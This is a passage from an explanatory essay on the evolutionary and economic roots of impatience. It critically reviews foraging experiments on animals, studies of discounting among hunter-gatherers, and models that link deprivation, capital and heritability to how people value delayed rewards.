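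Staying too long in a patch could be a sign of impatience, because the next drop of sugar water is in the patch the rat is already in, while the richer patch is further off. Kane and colleagues tested this by changing when the rats had to wait. In one condition, sugar water came as soon as the rat pressed, followed by a pause of about 13 seconds. In another, it came 3 seconds after the press, followed by a pause of about 10 seconds. The overall reward rate was the same, but the rats left 2.3 presses earlier when part of the wait came before the food. If rats stayed only because they disliked giving up a patch, as Carter and Redish had suggested, moving the delay should have made no difference.

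The rats did take pauses after food into account, but gave them less weight than delays before it. When Kane and colleagues lengthened the pause from 3 to 12 seconds, a second group of eight rats left 1.4 presses earlier, as they should. These rats then chose between a lever that brought 40 microlitres after a second and one that brought up to 120 microlitres after up to six seconds. A longer delay before the larger reward put them off more when it lowered their overall rate of reward than when a shorter pause afterwards made up for it.

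Of the ten models that Kane and colleagues compared, the best discounted all future rewards using the sum of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow. For three of the eight rats, a curve fitted to their foraging predicted their lever choices better than a curve fitted to those choices. But for all eight rats, the foraging curve predicted foraging better than the lever curve did. This is reasonable evidence for a bias shared across the two tasks, but not for a single curve that describes a rat's behaviour everywhere.

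The short-term rule should also produce overstaying in a realistic patch. The proof covers a patch with two helpings, but Kane and colleagues' patches held many. Suppose that each helping takes 10 seconds, that successive helpings yield 90, 82, 74 units and so on, and that travel takes another 10 seconds. The best policy is to leave after four helpings, which gives 312 units every 50 seconds. An animal that compares the next helping only with the first helping of the next patch leaves after six, because it ignores everything else it would find there. It gets 420 units every 70 seconds, a rate only 4% lower, so selection against overstaying would be weak.

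### Pigeons that will not leave

Pigeons are among the most impulsive animals in the two-key experiment. In *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) tested six pigeons in three versions of the experiment, all with a 40-second pause. In the two-key version, a pigeon could have two helpings of wheat after 5, 30 or 55 seconds, or four after 60. In the two patch versions, it first got two helpings in one and four in the other, and could then leave or stay for two more. This table compares the pigeons' usual preferences with the option that yields more food in the long run, ignoring time spent eating.

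| Delay to the smaller reward | Two keys | Patch, two helpings first | Patch, four helpings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Best: smaller. Chose: smaller | Best: leave, narrowly. Chose: stay | Best: stay. Chose: stay |
| 30 seconds | Best: larger. Chose: smaller | Best: stay. Chose: stay | Equal. Chose: stay |
| 55 seconds | Best: larger. Chose: smaller | Best: stay. Chose: stay | Best: leave. Chose: stay |

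The pigeons stayed whether staying brought the larger total or only the smaller reward, so they looked patient in the first case and impulsive in the second. They still stayed when Gomes-Ng and colleagues moved the "stay" key to the other side on half of the trials. With four helpings first, they stayed even when staying brought two more helpings in 60 seconds and leaving would have brought four in the same time. In the two-key choices, they turned down twice as much food when it meant waiting 60 seconds instead of 55. Neither the short-term rule nor any hyperbolic curve, however steep, predicts that choice.

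Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that a pigeon prefers to stay because the light that follows a "stay" peck signals food, while a peck on "leave" leads to a pause in which food never comes. Blue jays may be readier to leave than pigeons because they hide food in many places and have to move about to recover it. The jays also earned nearly all their food in daily eight-hour sessions, whereas the pigeons worked for an hour and got a meal afterwards, so short-sighted choices did the pigeons less harm.

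### Storing food and waiting for it

Jays that hide food may wait months before eating it. If patience were a general ability, the individuals that store the most food should also do well in tests of self-control. In *The domain specificity of intertemporal choice in pinyon jays*, Stevens and colleagues (2016) measured how much food pinyon jays hid, changed that amount experimentally, and compared it with how long the birds would wait in a laboratory task. They found no relationship, and birds made to store more did not become more patient. Hiding a seed takes only a moment and leaves the bird free to do other things, so storing food may never require it to resist a reward in front of it.

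Comparisons between species often treat a longer wait as a sign of better self-control. *Self-control* (Suter, Radford and Houston, 2026) collects figures in which chimpanzees waited about 123 seconds and bonobos 74 for three times as much food, while pigeons waited about 5 seconds for six times as much. Stevens and Stephens link the difference between the two apes to bonobos living where food is more plentiful, since an animal in a rich habitat loses more by waiting. Only five animals of each ape species took part, so the comparison between them is weak.

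Suter and colleagues point out that waiting longer does not always bring in more food. Marmosets took about 8 seconds to eat a small reward and 18 to eat one three times as large. If the small reward comes at once, both options give food at the same rate when the wait for the large one is 6 seconds (6 + 18 = 3 × 8), so the best maximum wait is 6 seconds. The energy marmosets use changes this very little. Real marmosets waited about 14 seconds, which is too long by this standard. But the calculation leaves out the pause between trials, because many animals seem to ignore it. If it included a 30-second pause, the best maximum wait would be 66 seconds, and the same marmosets would look impulsive.

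### What an ideal forager would look like

If an animal did maximise its long-run rate, would an experimenter be able to tell? Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, worked out how much immediate food such an animal would accept in place of a delayed reward. Let r be the size of the reward and t the time it takes. Let R be the food the animal gets elsewhere in each cycle, and T the time it spends elsewhere. The reward is then worth

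V = (r − tR/T) × T/(T + t)

The term tR/T is the food the animal could have found elsewhere during the wait. The fraction T/(T + t) allows for the fact that a longer pursuit takes up more of each cycle. In the standard experiment no food comes during the pause, so R is 0 and the formula becomes

V = r/(1 + t/T)

This is the hyperbolic curve, with k equal to one divided by the length of the pause. An ideal forager would therefore seem to discount hyperbolically, and would even reverse its preferences. With a pause of 30 seconds, it would choose 2 units after 5 seconds over 4 after 45, but if both delays were 30 seconds longer, it would choose the 4. It would switch because longer trials change which option brings in food faster, not because it was breaking a plan. With either set of delays, it would make the same choice at the start of the pause as at the end.

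So a hyperbolic curve is a sign of error only if it is steeper than this formula allows. Sutlief and colleagues attribute the extra steepness to animals giving too little weight to time outside a pursuit compared with time inside it, which they call the Malapportionment Hypothesis. In the example with 2 and 4 units, an animal will take the smaller reward if it treats the 30-second pause as shorter than 5 seconds. The same mistake does no harm when the animal is only accepting or refusing an opportunity, as long as it compares the opportunity's rate, r/t, with the rate elsewhere, R/T. Staying in a patch is a decision of this kind. One error could therefore explain why blue jays did well in patches and badly with two keys, even if they didn't ignore the pause completely. But it doesn't explain why rats stay in patches too long, or why pigeons stay when leaving would bring in more food.

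The single short-term rule that Stephens and Anderson proposed does not fit the evidence from jays or pigeons. But their proof shows that there would have been little selection against such a rule in animals that mostly decide whether to stay in a food patch or leave it. The best-supported part of the foraging account is that animals give more weight to time before food than to time after it. This could make an animal look impatient, and even abandon a plan, when its rewards were never at risk. It explains pigeons' failure to wait a few seconds better than it explains people's choices about money. Carter and colleagues note that people who maximised a rate would always take the smaller, earlier sum in the usual questionnaires. In Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, the short-term rule favours $50 in 26 weeks over $55 in 30, since 50/26 is more than 55/30, but 63% of people chose the $55.

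## Did ancestral life reward taking things at once?

David Stephens, the biologist behind the blue jay experiments, thinks they help to explain human impulsiveness. In a press release, Innovations Report's *Impulsive behavior may be relict of hunter-gatherer past*, he argued that the short-sighted rule that served foragers well does harm in the either-or choices that people now face about things like education, investment and marriage. This is an argument from evolutionary mismatch. A fuller version has five premises:

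1. For most of human history, food spoiled, was hard to store or guard, and went partly to anyone who asked for it.
2. Rewards that lay in the future often failed to arrive.
3. Selection therefore gave people motives that favour taking things at once.
4. Modern life offers refrigerators, savings accounts and contracts, along with cheap temptations.
5. People still have the old motives, which now cost them health and money.

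### Stores and shares

Many hunter-gatherers have stored food, including 34 of the 68 societies covered in *Food storage facilitates professional religious specialization in hunter–gatherer societies*. The Samoyed of Siberia kept salted and frozen fish and reindeer, the Yurok of California kept processed acorns, and the Ona of South America dried meat and fungi. Nomadic groups that hunt migrating animals also put the surplus aside for periods when the prey is thin or has moved away, according to *Exploring meat processing in the past*. But the BaYaka, who forage in the Congo River basin, have no methods of storing food, according to *Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies*.

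These are recent peoples, so the even split does not mean that half of our ancestors stored food. Storing food matters most where winter cuts off the supply, and people settled Siberia and the Americas only in the last few tens of thousands of years. Earlier foragers in the tropics may have lived more like the BaYaka.

But spoilage lowers the value of large rewards, whether they arrive soon or late. Suppose a family can eat only 10 kilos of meat before the rest rots. To them, 15 kilos in five days is worth no more than 10 kilos in five days, so they should take 10 kilos today instead. For the same reason, they should prefer 10 kilos in thirty days to 15 in thirty-five. Spoilage can therefore make foragers look impatient, but it can't make them reverse their preference and break a plan as the rewards get closer.

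Sharing has the same effect if other people claim whatever a forager has to spare. The Hadza of Tanzania share food widely, but in a game described in Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*, they rarely shared equally when they could keep more, and many took everything. PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* attributes the equality of Hadza camps to people demanding their share. In experiments with honey-filled straws, described in Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved*, how much Hadza people gave to a common pot depended on their camp's norms, not personal preference.

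However, sharing also gives foragers a way to save. Hunting luck is so uneven that hunter-gatherers could not survive without sharing food, according to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*. A hunter who gives away meat today eats other people's meat on days when he catches nothing. Like the food that adults give to children, this is a delayed payoff that foragers depended on, so it cannot have failed very often.

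### Rewards not yet in hand

The claim that future rewards often failed to arrive can explain broken plans only if the risk takes a particular form. A risk that builds up day by day gives exponential discounting, or Sozou's curve if the rate is unknown, and neither makes a careful animal change its mind. But suppose 40% of expected rewards never come, however long the wait. A forager choosing between 10 units of food due in thirty days and 15 due in thirty-five should prefer the 15, which are worth 9 to her on average, against 6 for the 10. If, on day thirty, the 10 are in front of her and the 15 are still only expected, she should take the 10, because the 15 are still worth only 9 on average.

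A person with a β of 0.6 would make these choices, and here they are sensible. Suppose she can wait to see whether each reward appears but can take only one. If she always waits for the 15, she gets 0.6 × 15, or 9, on average. If she takes the 10 when they appear and otherwise waits for the 15, she averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9, or 9.6. If both rewards were certain, the same habit would get her 10 instead of 15.

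This version of the mismatch argument predicts present bias, not just impatience. It depends on a sharp difference between having a reward and expecting one, even within the hour. Fruit on a distant tree might meet that condition, since another animal may already have eaten it, but a share of a campmate's kill probably does not.

### One stock cube or five

If conditions like these favour impatience, people who still live by foraging should choose immediate rewards more often than their neighbours. In *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions*, Salali and Migliano (2015) offered 186 adults in the Republic of Congo one stock cube, a highly valued flavouring there, today or five tomorrow. Fifty-three were Mbendjele BaYaka from two forest camps, where people lived mainly by hunting and gathering. Another 111 Mbendjele lived in a camp in a logging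 town, where they bought most of what they consumed. The other 22 adults were Bantu farmers.

About 81% of the forest group took the single cube, compared with 45% of the town group and 41% of the farmers. The forest group was therefore 1.8 times as likely as the town group to take it. Salali and Migliano write that the forest group discounted the future five times as much, but that figure is an odds ratio. The farmers' choices did not differ significantly from the town group's, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 22 farmers.

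Stock cubes keep well, so spoilage cannot explain these choices. Salali and Migliano point to sharing on demand and to norms against accumulating goods. They also argue that steep discounting is adaptive because it stops wealth and hierarchy from building up. That might benefit the camp, but it does not explain why one person would give up four cubes. A simpler explanation is that other people would have claimed the extra cubes.

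Time preference alone can hardly explain the results. If five cubes are worth five times as much as one, someone who takes one today over five tomorrow is treating a day's delay as a loss of more than 80% of the value. Nobody who discounted all delayed rewards that steeply would plant a crop, yet about two in five of the farmers chose the single cube. They may have wanted it for that evening's meal, or doubted that the five would come. Salali and Migliano also saw that people in the forest moved often, so some may not have expected to be in the same camp the next day.

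### Distrust, need or custom?

In *The Developmental Origins of Risk and Time Preferences Across Diverse Societies*, Amir, Jordan and colleagues (2019) offered 369 children and teenagers one candy today or between one and five tomorrow. Children from remote communities of the Shuar, who forage, hunt, fish and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon, chose to wait less often than children in the United States and Argentina. The odds of waiting were about four times as high among the American children as among the remote Shuar. Children in India also chose to wait more often than the remote Shuar, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also considered whether trust in the experimenter affected the children's choices.

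Distrust does not seem to explain the gap. The researcher usually stayed in a hut in the Shuar villages, so the children could find them if the candy did not come. Younger children also behaved differently from older ones but reported the same level of trust.

Some of the remote Shuar children took today's candy every time, and others waited every time. Always taking it was more common among younger children, and always waiting was more common among older ones. Amir and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the children's work, since in similar Amazonian groups young children mostly look for food they can eat at once, while older ones go after food that takes longer to obtain.

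Adults in Madagascar gave more puzzling results. In *Risk and Time Choices*, Tucker offered people a choice of 1,000 ariary at once, 1,400 after a week, 2,200 after 90 days or 2,600 after 180. The participants were Mikea, Masikoro and Vezo, who describe themselves as hunter-gatherers, farmers and fishers respectively, although all their households mix these activities, according to a grant record on Grantome, a research funding database. People who discount at a constant rate should choose the 2,600 if a year's delay removes less than about half of a sum's value for them, and should take the 1,000 only if they discount at almost 5% a day or more.

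The anthropologist Michael Gurven, commenting on Tucker, noted that people with less secure food supplies were more patient and people with more market income were less patient, the opposite of what we would expect from the mismatch argument. Patient people also tended to take more risks. Gurven wondered whether the participants, who had already sat through several interviews, were confused or irritated and just picked the third option in both games. Tucker has since given more weight to culture, arguing in *From risk and time preferences to cultural models of causality* that people in this region attribute unpredictable events partly to God and ancestors.

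Need may also explain some impatience. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, found that people's answers in Mali about taking money sooner or later varied with their savings and with financial shocks. Someone with a sick child and no savings has a good reason to take money today, however patient she usually is. So the premise that modern life offers secure savings is false for many people, and their impatience may suit their circumstances.

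In *Patience in foraging-horticultural society*, Godoy, Byron and colleagues (2004) measured, over five quarters, the patience of 154 Tsimane', who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' were more impatient than people in Western societies, but those with more schooling were more patient. The evidence on wealth was mixed, which Godoy and colleagues think is probably because the Tsimane' share so much. The Cato Institute describes a related study in which researchers returned after five years and found that the incomes of the most patient villagers had risen. This suggests that impatience lowers income where people can earn wages, but the more patient villagers were also better educated, which could have raised their incomes by itself.

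These studies suggest that people who live by foraging often take immediate rewards, but they are weak evidence for an inherited motive. The stock cube and candy experiments compared only today with tomorrow, so they could not detect present bias. Salali and Migliano found that town and forest groups of the same people chose very differently. If impatience fades when people move to a town and take paid work, it may be a response to their present conditions rather than something left over from the past.

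Patient people might also be more likely to move to town. Amir and colleagues addressed this by studying a second group of Shuar, in a valley that roads had recently reached and where most families had lived for a long time. Children in the valley were more patient than the remote children, though this result was borderline, and older children in the valley were less patient than younger ones.

### Foragers and apes that wait

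A motive to take everything at once would have served foragers badly in many activities. People who dry meat for the winter work now for food they will eat months later. Besides the long childhoods and bow-making discussed earlier, foragers invest in relationships that benefit them over years, as Gurven pointed out in the same comment. The Mikea farm as well as forage, and Michael Price and Rebecca Bliege Bird, also commenting on Tucker, note that farming brings in more energy on average but takes longer to produce food and carries more risk.

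People are not always more patient than other apes, either. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007) let 19 chimpanzees and 20 people, in Leipzig and at Harvard, choose between two pieces of food immediately and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees got grape halves, and the people picked a snack such as peanuts or M&M's. In the first session, chimpanzees waited on 72% of trials and people on 19%. When another 20 people could have either amount immediately, they took the larger one 78% of the time, so people did want the larger amount. In a later experiment, reported in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees waited two minutes on 55% of trials, so the 72% figure may overstate their patience.

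Waiting two minutes was probably a greater burden for the people than for the chimpanzees, which had less to do and less choice of food. Rosati and colleagues accept that this burden may have differed. But when a third group of 20 people chose between 20 cents at once and 60 cents after two minutes, they waited on 57% of trials. On a questionnaire about imaginary sums, people's answers implied that they would wait up to 172 days for $60 instead of taking $20 today.

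People were least patient about food, which their ancestors also wanted, and most patient about money, which did not exist for most of human evolution. This fits the lower β that Cheung and colleagues found for rewards other than money. If inherited motives now do harm, we should expect it mainly when modern life makes food, or something that acts on the same appetites, easy to get.

### Three kinds of mismatch

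The mismatch argument combines three changes that may have separate effects.

| What changed | Example | What would show a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff from waiting | Food and money now keep safely | People go on taking the smaller reward long after learning that the larger one is safe |
| The strength of the temptation | Refined food | People who keep to their plans around ordinary food break them around refined food |
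| The form of the choice | Saving for a pension | The same people choose better when the same payoffs come in a familiar form |

A change in the payoff from waiting does lasting harm only if people's motives fail to adjust to it. The difference between the choices made in the forest and in the town suggests that motives adjust at least partly. But 45% of the townspeople still took one cube immediately over five later, and we do not know whether they did so out of habit or because it was a sensible choice.

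Stronger temptations can do harm even if people discount as their ancestors did. Someone with a β of 0.6 values 15 units of future health at 9 today. She turns down a snack worth 8, so her present bias does not change her choice. If food companies develop a snack worth 12, she will plan to refuse it next month but eat it when it is in front of her. Present bias breaks plans only when the immediate reward is worth between 60% and 100% of the later one, and refined food may put many more temptations in that range.

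New foods also bring benefits. Amir and colleagues report that the Shuar near the roads have a higher body mass index and more cholesterol in their blood than the remote Shuar, but also that Shuar communities that buy more from markets are better nourished.

Changes in the form of a choice can mislead people even when the rewards are ordinary. A forager who leaves a tree too early finds out within minutes and can do better at the next one, but someone who saves too little for a pension finds out at seventy and cannot try again. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* (Bourgeois-Gironde, 2012) suggests that taking small rewards at once may help people pursue long-term goals by removing the temptation. That works for a berry that takes a second to eat, but not for a pension, where each small reward reduces the larger one.

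Experiments can test this by offering the same payoffs as a foraging patch and as a choice between two options. Carter and colleagues tried this with students, but the students were not impulsive even in the two-key version, so the experiment could not show whether the patch reduces impulsiveness. The evidence from monkeys is stronger. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) found that four rhesus monkeys were more patient in patches than with the usual two options.

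### Can anyone test the story?

Some critics complain that one can invent an ancestral environment to fit any behaviour, and the literature on patience gives them some support. Salali and Migliano argue that unpredictable food makes people impatient. Rosati and colleagues suggest that it made chimpanzees patient, because their fruit grows in small, unreliable patches and they have to wait and work to get it. If either result had come out the other way, unpredictable food could still have explained it.

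The two accounts need not conflict, because "unpredictable" can mean either that food is hard to find or that food an animal has already found may disappear. An animal that has found scarce food should be willing to wait for more of it, since it may do no better elsewhere, but waiting is a mistake if the food may disappear. To make an account testable, researchers have to specify which kind of unpredictability ancestors faced and support this with evidence other than the impatience they are trying to explain, such as records of how often foragers lose food they have located.

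Evolutionary explanations make some predictions that could clearly turn out to be false. Rosati (2019) describes how biologists use evolutionary theory to predict where people and animals will depart from economists' idea of rational choice. Robson and Robalino expect their model to yield testable hypotheses about how a country's ancestral environment affects its people's time preferences today. If present bias evolved because expected rewards often failed to arrive, people should be most biased about rewards they can see and consume at once, and hardly biased when choosing between two promises. Foragers who take a smaller reward at once in their daily work should also end up with more food than those who wait for a larger one. If they end up with less, the habit was never useful in conditions like theirs.

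Researchers also need to show that the habit does harm now, and whether it does depends on how they measure harm. A person who saves nothing may be poorer in old age and regret it without having had fewer children, so selection may not be working against the habit.

Salali and Migliano propose testing whether the motive persists by following the same people as they move from the forest camps to towns. If the newcomers soon start waiting for the five cubes, their earlier choices were a response to life in the forest. If they still take one cube for years, even though the visitors always come back and nobody claims the extra cubes, a mismatch becomes much more plausible.

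## Is impatience inherited or adjusted to conditions?

Mbendjele people in a Congolese logging town chose to wait for five stock cubes much more often than those in forest camps did. The mismatch argument assumes that people carry an ancestral level of impatience into new conditions, but they may instead have evolved the ability to adjust their impatience to the conditions they meet. Biologists call this ability plasticity. If discounting is plastic, two people with the same genes could differ greatly in patience and both be well adapted.

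### Why selection can favour adjustment

Robson and Robalino show why a type that adjusts should outgrow one that doesn't. Their animals breed at ages one and two, and none dies before then. The environment switches at random between two states, say wet and dry, and each spell lasts long enough for the population's mix of ages to settle. The animals have two ways of living, one of which yields more young in wet spells and the other more in dry ones. If an animal has u offspring at each age, the Euler-Lotka equation is 1 = u/λ + u/λ², which gives

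λ = (u + √(u² + 4u))/2

The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the two kinds of spell are equally common.

| Type | Offspring at each age, wet | Offspring at each age, dry | Growth, wet | Growth, dry | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lives the first way | 0.52 | 0.46 | 2.6% | −5.5% | −1.5% |
| Always lives the second way | 0.48 | 0.50 | −2.7% | 0% | −1.4% |
| Switches to suit the spell | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2.6% | 0% | 1.3% |

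If the three types start equal in number, the one that switches outnumbers each of the others by at least about fourteen to one after a century.

No animal dies early in this example, so the growth-plus-mortality rule makes the favoured discount rate equal to the growth rate. For the type that switches, that rate is 2.6% a year in wet spells and zero in dry ones, so an animal that can tell the spells apart should be less patient in wet ones. But the two ways of living differ in how many young they yield, not in when the young arrive. The example therefore proves only that matching behaviour to conditions is advantageous, and Robson and Robalino extend the conclusion to patience.

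The argument requires that individuals can observe a cue and that their ancestors experienced both states often enough for selection to produce the response. Once the capacity has evolved, individuals can respond quickly. Robson and Robalino cite North American red squirrels, which began breeding 18 days earlier when warming made spruce cones more plentiful.

### Short lives and present-oriented behaviour

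In a 1997 study, the psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly looked for this kind of adjustment across Chicago's 77 community areas. Male life expectancy, leaving out deaths by homicide, ranged from 54 to 77 years. Where it was lower, homicide was more common and women had children younger. Wilson and Daly took both as signs that people discount the future more steeply when they expect shorter lives. But they did not measure anyone's discounting, and poor neighbourhoods differ from rich ones in many ways besides death rates.

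Pepper and Nettle (2017), in *The behavioural constellation of deprivation*, built a broader theory on the same idea. They argue that people with less money and status have less control over whether they will receive delayed rewards, so it makes sense for them to care less about those rewards. Their main example is the risk of dying from causes that people cannot change through their own behaviour.

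Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer (2017) agreed that limited control matters but denied that mortality is the main mechanism, because death rates are far too low to explain people's impatience. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, cite figures from 53 countries, where people valued a reward 46% less if it was delayed by a year. Even if poor people faced ten times the average risk of dying, that risk would justify a discount of only 1.5%.

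Daly himself, writing with Ramos and Perry (2017), called the theory compelling but listed facts that fit it poorly. Poor people are sometimes eager to educate their children, and substance abuse is sometimes more common among the better off. People's beliefs about local death rates can also be too distorted to guide a sensible adjustment.

### Deprivation in England

Tunney and James (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, used a large survey of older people in England to compare choices about money with deprivation. About 1,060 people aged 50 to 74 made twelve choices between £25 in two weeks and a larger sum, from £26 to £45, in one or two months, and a computer picked one choice to pay out. On average they chose the larger sum 7.7 times.

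People in the two most deprived fifths of neighbourhoods chose it about 1.1 fewer times on average than people in the least deprived fifth, after allowing for age, sex, occupation and schooling. When Tunney and James also allowed for cognitive test scores and for how people ranked themselves on a social ladder, the gap for the most deprived fifth shrank to 0.8 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap for the next fifth was still 1.0. Together, these factors explained less than a tenth of the variation between people. Every payment was at least two weeks away, so the choices don't measure present bias.

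A survey like this cannot show whether poverty makes people impatient or impatience makes them poor. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) cites evidence for both, including a review that found robust causal evidence for only one effect of poverty on decisions, steeper discounting. But scarcity doesn't always make people less patient. According to *Take the money now or later?* (2023), a press account of psychological research, people who feel short of money favour quick gains only when the shortage threatens their immediate needs. Du Buisson de Courson describes surveys and experiments in which shortages that threatened later needs made people more patient.

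### Does childhood set the level?

Tunney and James suspect that scarcity early in life permanently sets a person's impatience. That would be adaptive if childhood conditions predicted adult ones. Someone who grew up poor and became rich would then have a level of impatience suited to their childhood but not their adulthood, a mismatch that arises within a single lifetime. Their own data cannot test this, because everyone in the sample was over fifty and the deprivation scores described where participants lived at the time of the study.

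In 2011, Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues reported that American students who read about rising violence became less patient if they had grown up relatively poor and more patient if they had grown up relatively rich. Pepper, Nettle and colleagues tried three times to repeat this with British participants and reported in 2017 that they had not found the effect in any of the three attempts. They had changed the reading material to make it credible to British readers, which might explain the different results, but the original result is weak support for a lasting childhood effect.

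### What waiting costs

Mell and colleagues explain how poor people could be more impatient even if every reward is certain to arrive and nobody faces a higher risk of death. A person can turn a reward into capital, meaning anything that helps her produce more or stay alive, such as muscle, a skill, a shelter or a car. If the reward comes a year later, she loses what the capital would have yielded that year, which Mell and colleagues call a waiting cost.

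In their model, an individual divides what she produces between adding to her capital and having offspring. The best policy is to put everything into growth up to a certain size and everything into offspring after that. In the simplest version, mortality is the same for everyone and capital affects only output. The discount rate during growth then equals the extra output that one more unit of capital would bring each year. Suppose someone with capital w produces 0.2√w a year and mortality is 2% a year. One more unit of capital then adds 0.1/√w a year.

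| Capital | Output per year | Discount rate | Sum in a year worth the same as 100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10% | 110 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5% | 105 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 3.3% | 103 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 2% | 102 |

She stops growing when her capital reaches 25, because another unit would then add no more than the mortality rate. From then on, mortality sets her discount rate. Before that, it doesn't affect her choice between an early and a late reward, because she has no offspring until she stops growing. If she dies before having any, either reward is wasted.

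Two people with the same inherited rule and the same chance of dying would therefore discount at different rates if they started with different amounts of capital, 10% for a capital of 1 and 5% for a capital of 4. But the model also predicts patience in places so barren that extra capital adds little. Poor people usually turn out to be more impatient, so Mell and colleagues infer that deprivation mostly means starting with little capital where more would help. Because they chose this interpretation to fit the evidence, a fairer test would be their prediction that people should be more patient in countries with strong welfare states.

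They also admit that the model wrongly implies that people born with more capital should have children sooner, whereas better-off people have their first child later. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Du Buisson de Courson notes that about ten million Americans a year take out payday loans at annual interest of around 400%. Waiting costs can explain such borrowing only if the money has an equally valuable use, such as repairing the car that a borrower needs to get to work.

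### Needing money now and later

Du Buisson de Courson objects that need alone does not justify impatience. Someone who needs to eat today will also need to eat later, so if she expects to stay poor, money should be as useful to her then as now. The model of Mell and colleagues avoids this objection only because it assumes that people expect to become better off.

Du Buisson de Courson instead explains impatience with a threshold below which basic needs go unmet. A tenant within a few euros of making this month's rent can be fairly sure that €50 would determine whether she can pay. By next month her finances may have drifted too far above or below the threshold for €50 to make that difference. She should therefore prefer the money now, even if she expects, on average, to be no better off next month.

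In the simplest version of the model, later resources are √2 times as uncertain as earlier ones, and a person at the threshold should treat €1 in the first period as worth up to €1.41 in the second. The effect is larger when she is more certain about her present position. People slightly above the threshold should be unusually patient, because their present needs are safe but their later ones are not. This implies that the middle class is more patient than the rich, but Du Buisson de Courson knows of no data that support this prediction.

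Tannira and Bettencourt show how a shortage can look like a high discount rate. Suppose two people both discount at 3% a year and are deciding whether to save enough for their spending to grow by 1% a year. Under a typical assumption about how quickly extra spending loses its value, someone far above subsistence should save if the return is at least 5%. Someone who spends only 10% more than she needs to survive should save only if the return is at least 25%, because each euro she gives up now hurts far more.

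### What twins reveal

Genes could still account for some of the differences in impatience between people. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so researchers usually attribute any greater resemblance between identical twins to genes. Heritability is the share of the variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences.

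In 2011, Andrey Anokhin and colleagues offered adolescent twins $7 at once or $10 in a week. The researchers estimated the heritability of this choice at 30% when the twins were 12 and 51% when they were 14. In 2018, Sandra Sanchez-Roige and colleagues examined the DNA of about 23,000 adults and attributed 12% of the variation in discounting to common genetic variants. Estimates based on common variants are usually lower than those from twin studies, partly because they leave out rare variants.

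These figures are compatible with plasticity, because even a highly heritable trait can respond to conditions. Height is highly heritable, yet better food has made whole populations taller. Genes may also affect how strongly a person responds to conditions. Because Anokhin and colleagues offered only one pair of rewards, they could not separate a high discount rate from present bias.

### Crops and patience

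Natural selection or culture might also have made some populations more patient than others. A farmer who plants gives up food and time now for a harvest months later, and gains more by waiting when the harvest is bigger. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, found that people whose ancestors lived where climate and soil allowed higher crop yields are more oriented towards the long term today.

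Galor and Özak used potential yields, which depend on climate and soil, instead of actual harvests, because patient people may simply farm better. But patient people might have moved to fertile land, so Galor and Özak also used the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. New crops such as maize and potatoes raised potential yields by different amounts in different places. These changes came after people had settled there, so earlier migration by patient people cannot easily explain a link between the changes and patience today.

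Galor and Özak also compared the children of immigrants within the same host country. These children grew up under the same national laws and economy, but their parents came from places with different potential yields. Those yields were still linked to the children's patience, so families must pass on some of the difference in patience.

Families pass on habits and beliefs as well as genes, so the comparison of immigrants' children cannot separate genetic from cultural inheritance, though a study of adopted children might. Galor and Özak attribute the effect to selection, adaptation and learning together, and describe its influence on behaviour such as saving and smoking as culturally embodied.

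Five centuries, or about 20 generations, is enough time for genes to have contributed. If heritability is 30%, average patience would rise by half a standard deviation over that period if each generation's parents, counted once for each surviving child, were 0.08 standard deviations more patient than their generation as a whole. This selection is modest but would have to continue for centuries, whereas parents can teach thrift in one generation. Also, long-term orientation measures attitudes, such as how much people value thrift, and does not show whether they break their plans.

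Robson and Robalino propose looking at ancestral death rates. Where mortality was high, birth rates must have been high too, so selection should have favoured steeper discounting. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, Sweden ranks among the most patient countries and Egypt ranks as impatient. Robson and Robalino ask whether Sweden had lower mortality and fertility than Egypt, but leave the question open.

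### Adjustable rates and broken plans

A discount rate that changes with circumstances, like one that changes with age, can look like present bias without causing anyone to break a plan. In the example based on Mell and colleagues' model, the person who starts with a capital of 1 should take 100 now over 108 in a year. Her capital will have grown to 9 by year 20, so she should prefer 108 in year 21 to 100 in year 20. When year 20 arrives, she waits for the 108 as planned.

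The tenant near the threshold may really change her mind. A month ahead, she chooses the larger, later sum because she does not know whether she will be short of money. If she then falls short, she takes the smaller, earlier one. This is not time inconsistency either, because she is responding to new information about her finances. Binding herself to the original plan would leave her worse off.

If a person's patience adjusts to her state, she is truly inconsistent when she could have predicted a change in that state but didn't allow for it. Someone who has just eaten may plan to skip the next meal, although she knows she will be hungry by then. If hunger makes her less patient and she hasn't planned for that, she will break the plan without having learned anything new. To test whether present bias itself adjusts to conditions, researchers would have to ask the same people about near and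 distant rewards at different levels of need, and ask again when the distant rewards come due.

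## Do newer and older drives compete in the brain?

Someone who has planned to skip a meal and then smells food cooking may want to eat and want to refuse at the same time. A popular explanation is that an ancient part of the brain, shared with reptiles, produces the impulse to eat, and a newer part, largest in humans, sometimes holds it back. If this were right, present bias could exist without an evolutionary advantage of its own, because it would appear whenever the older part prevailed.

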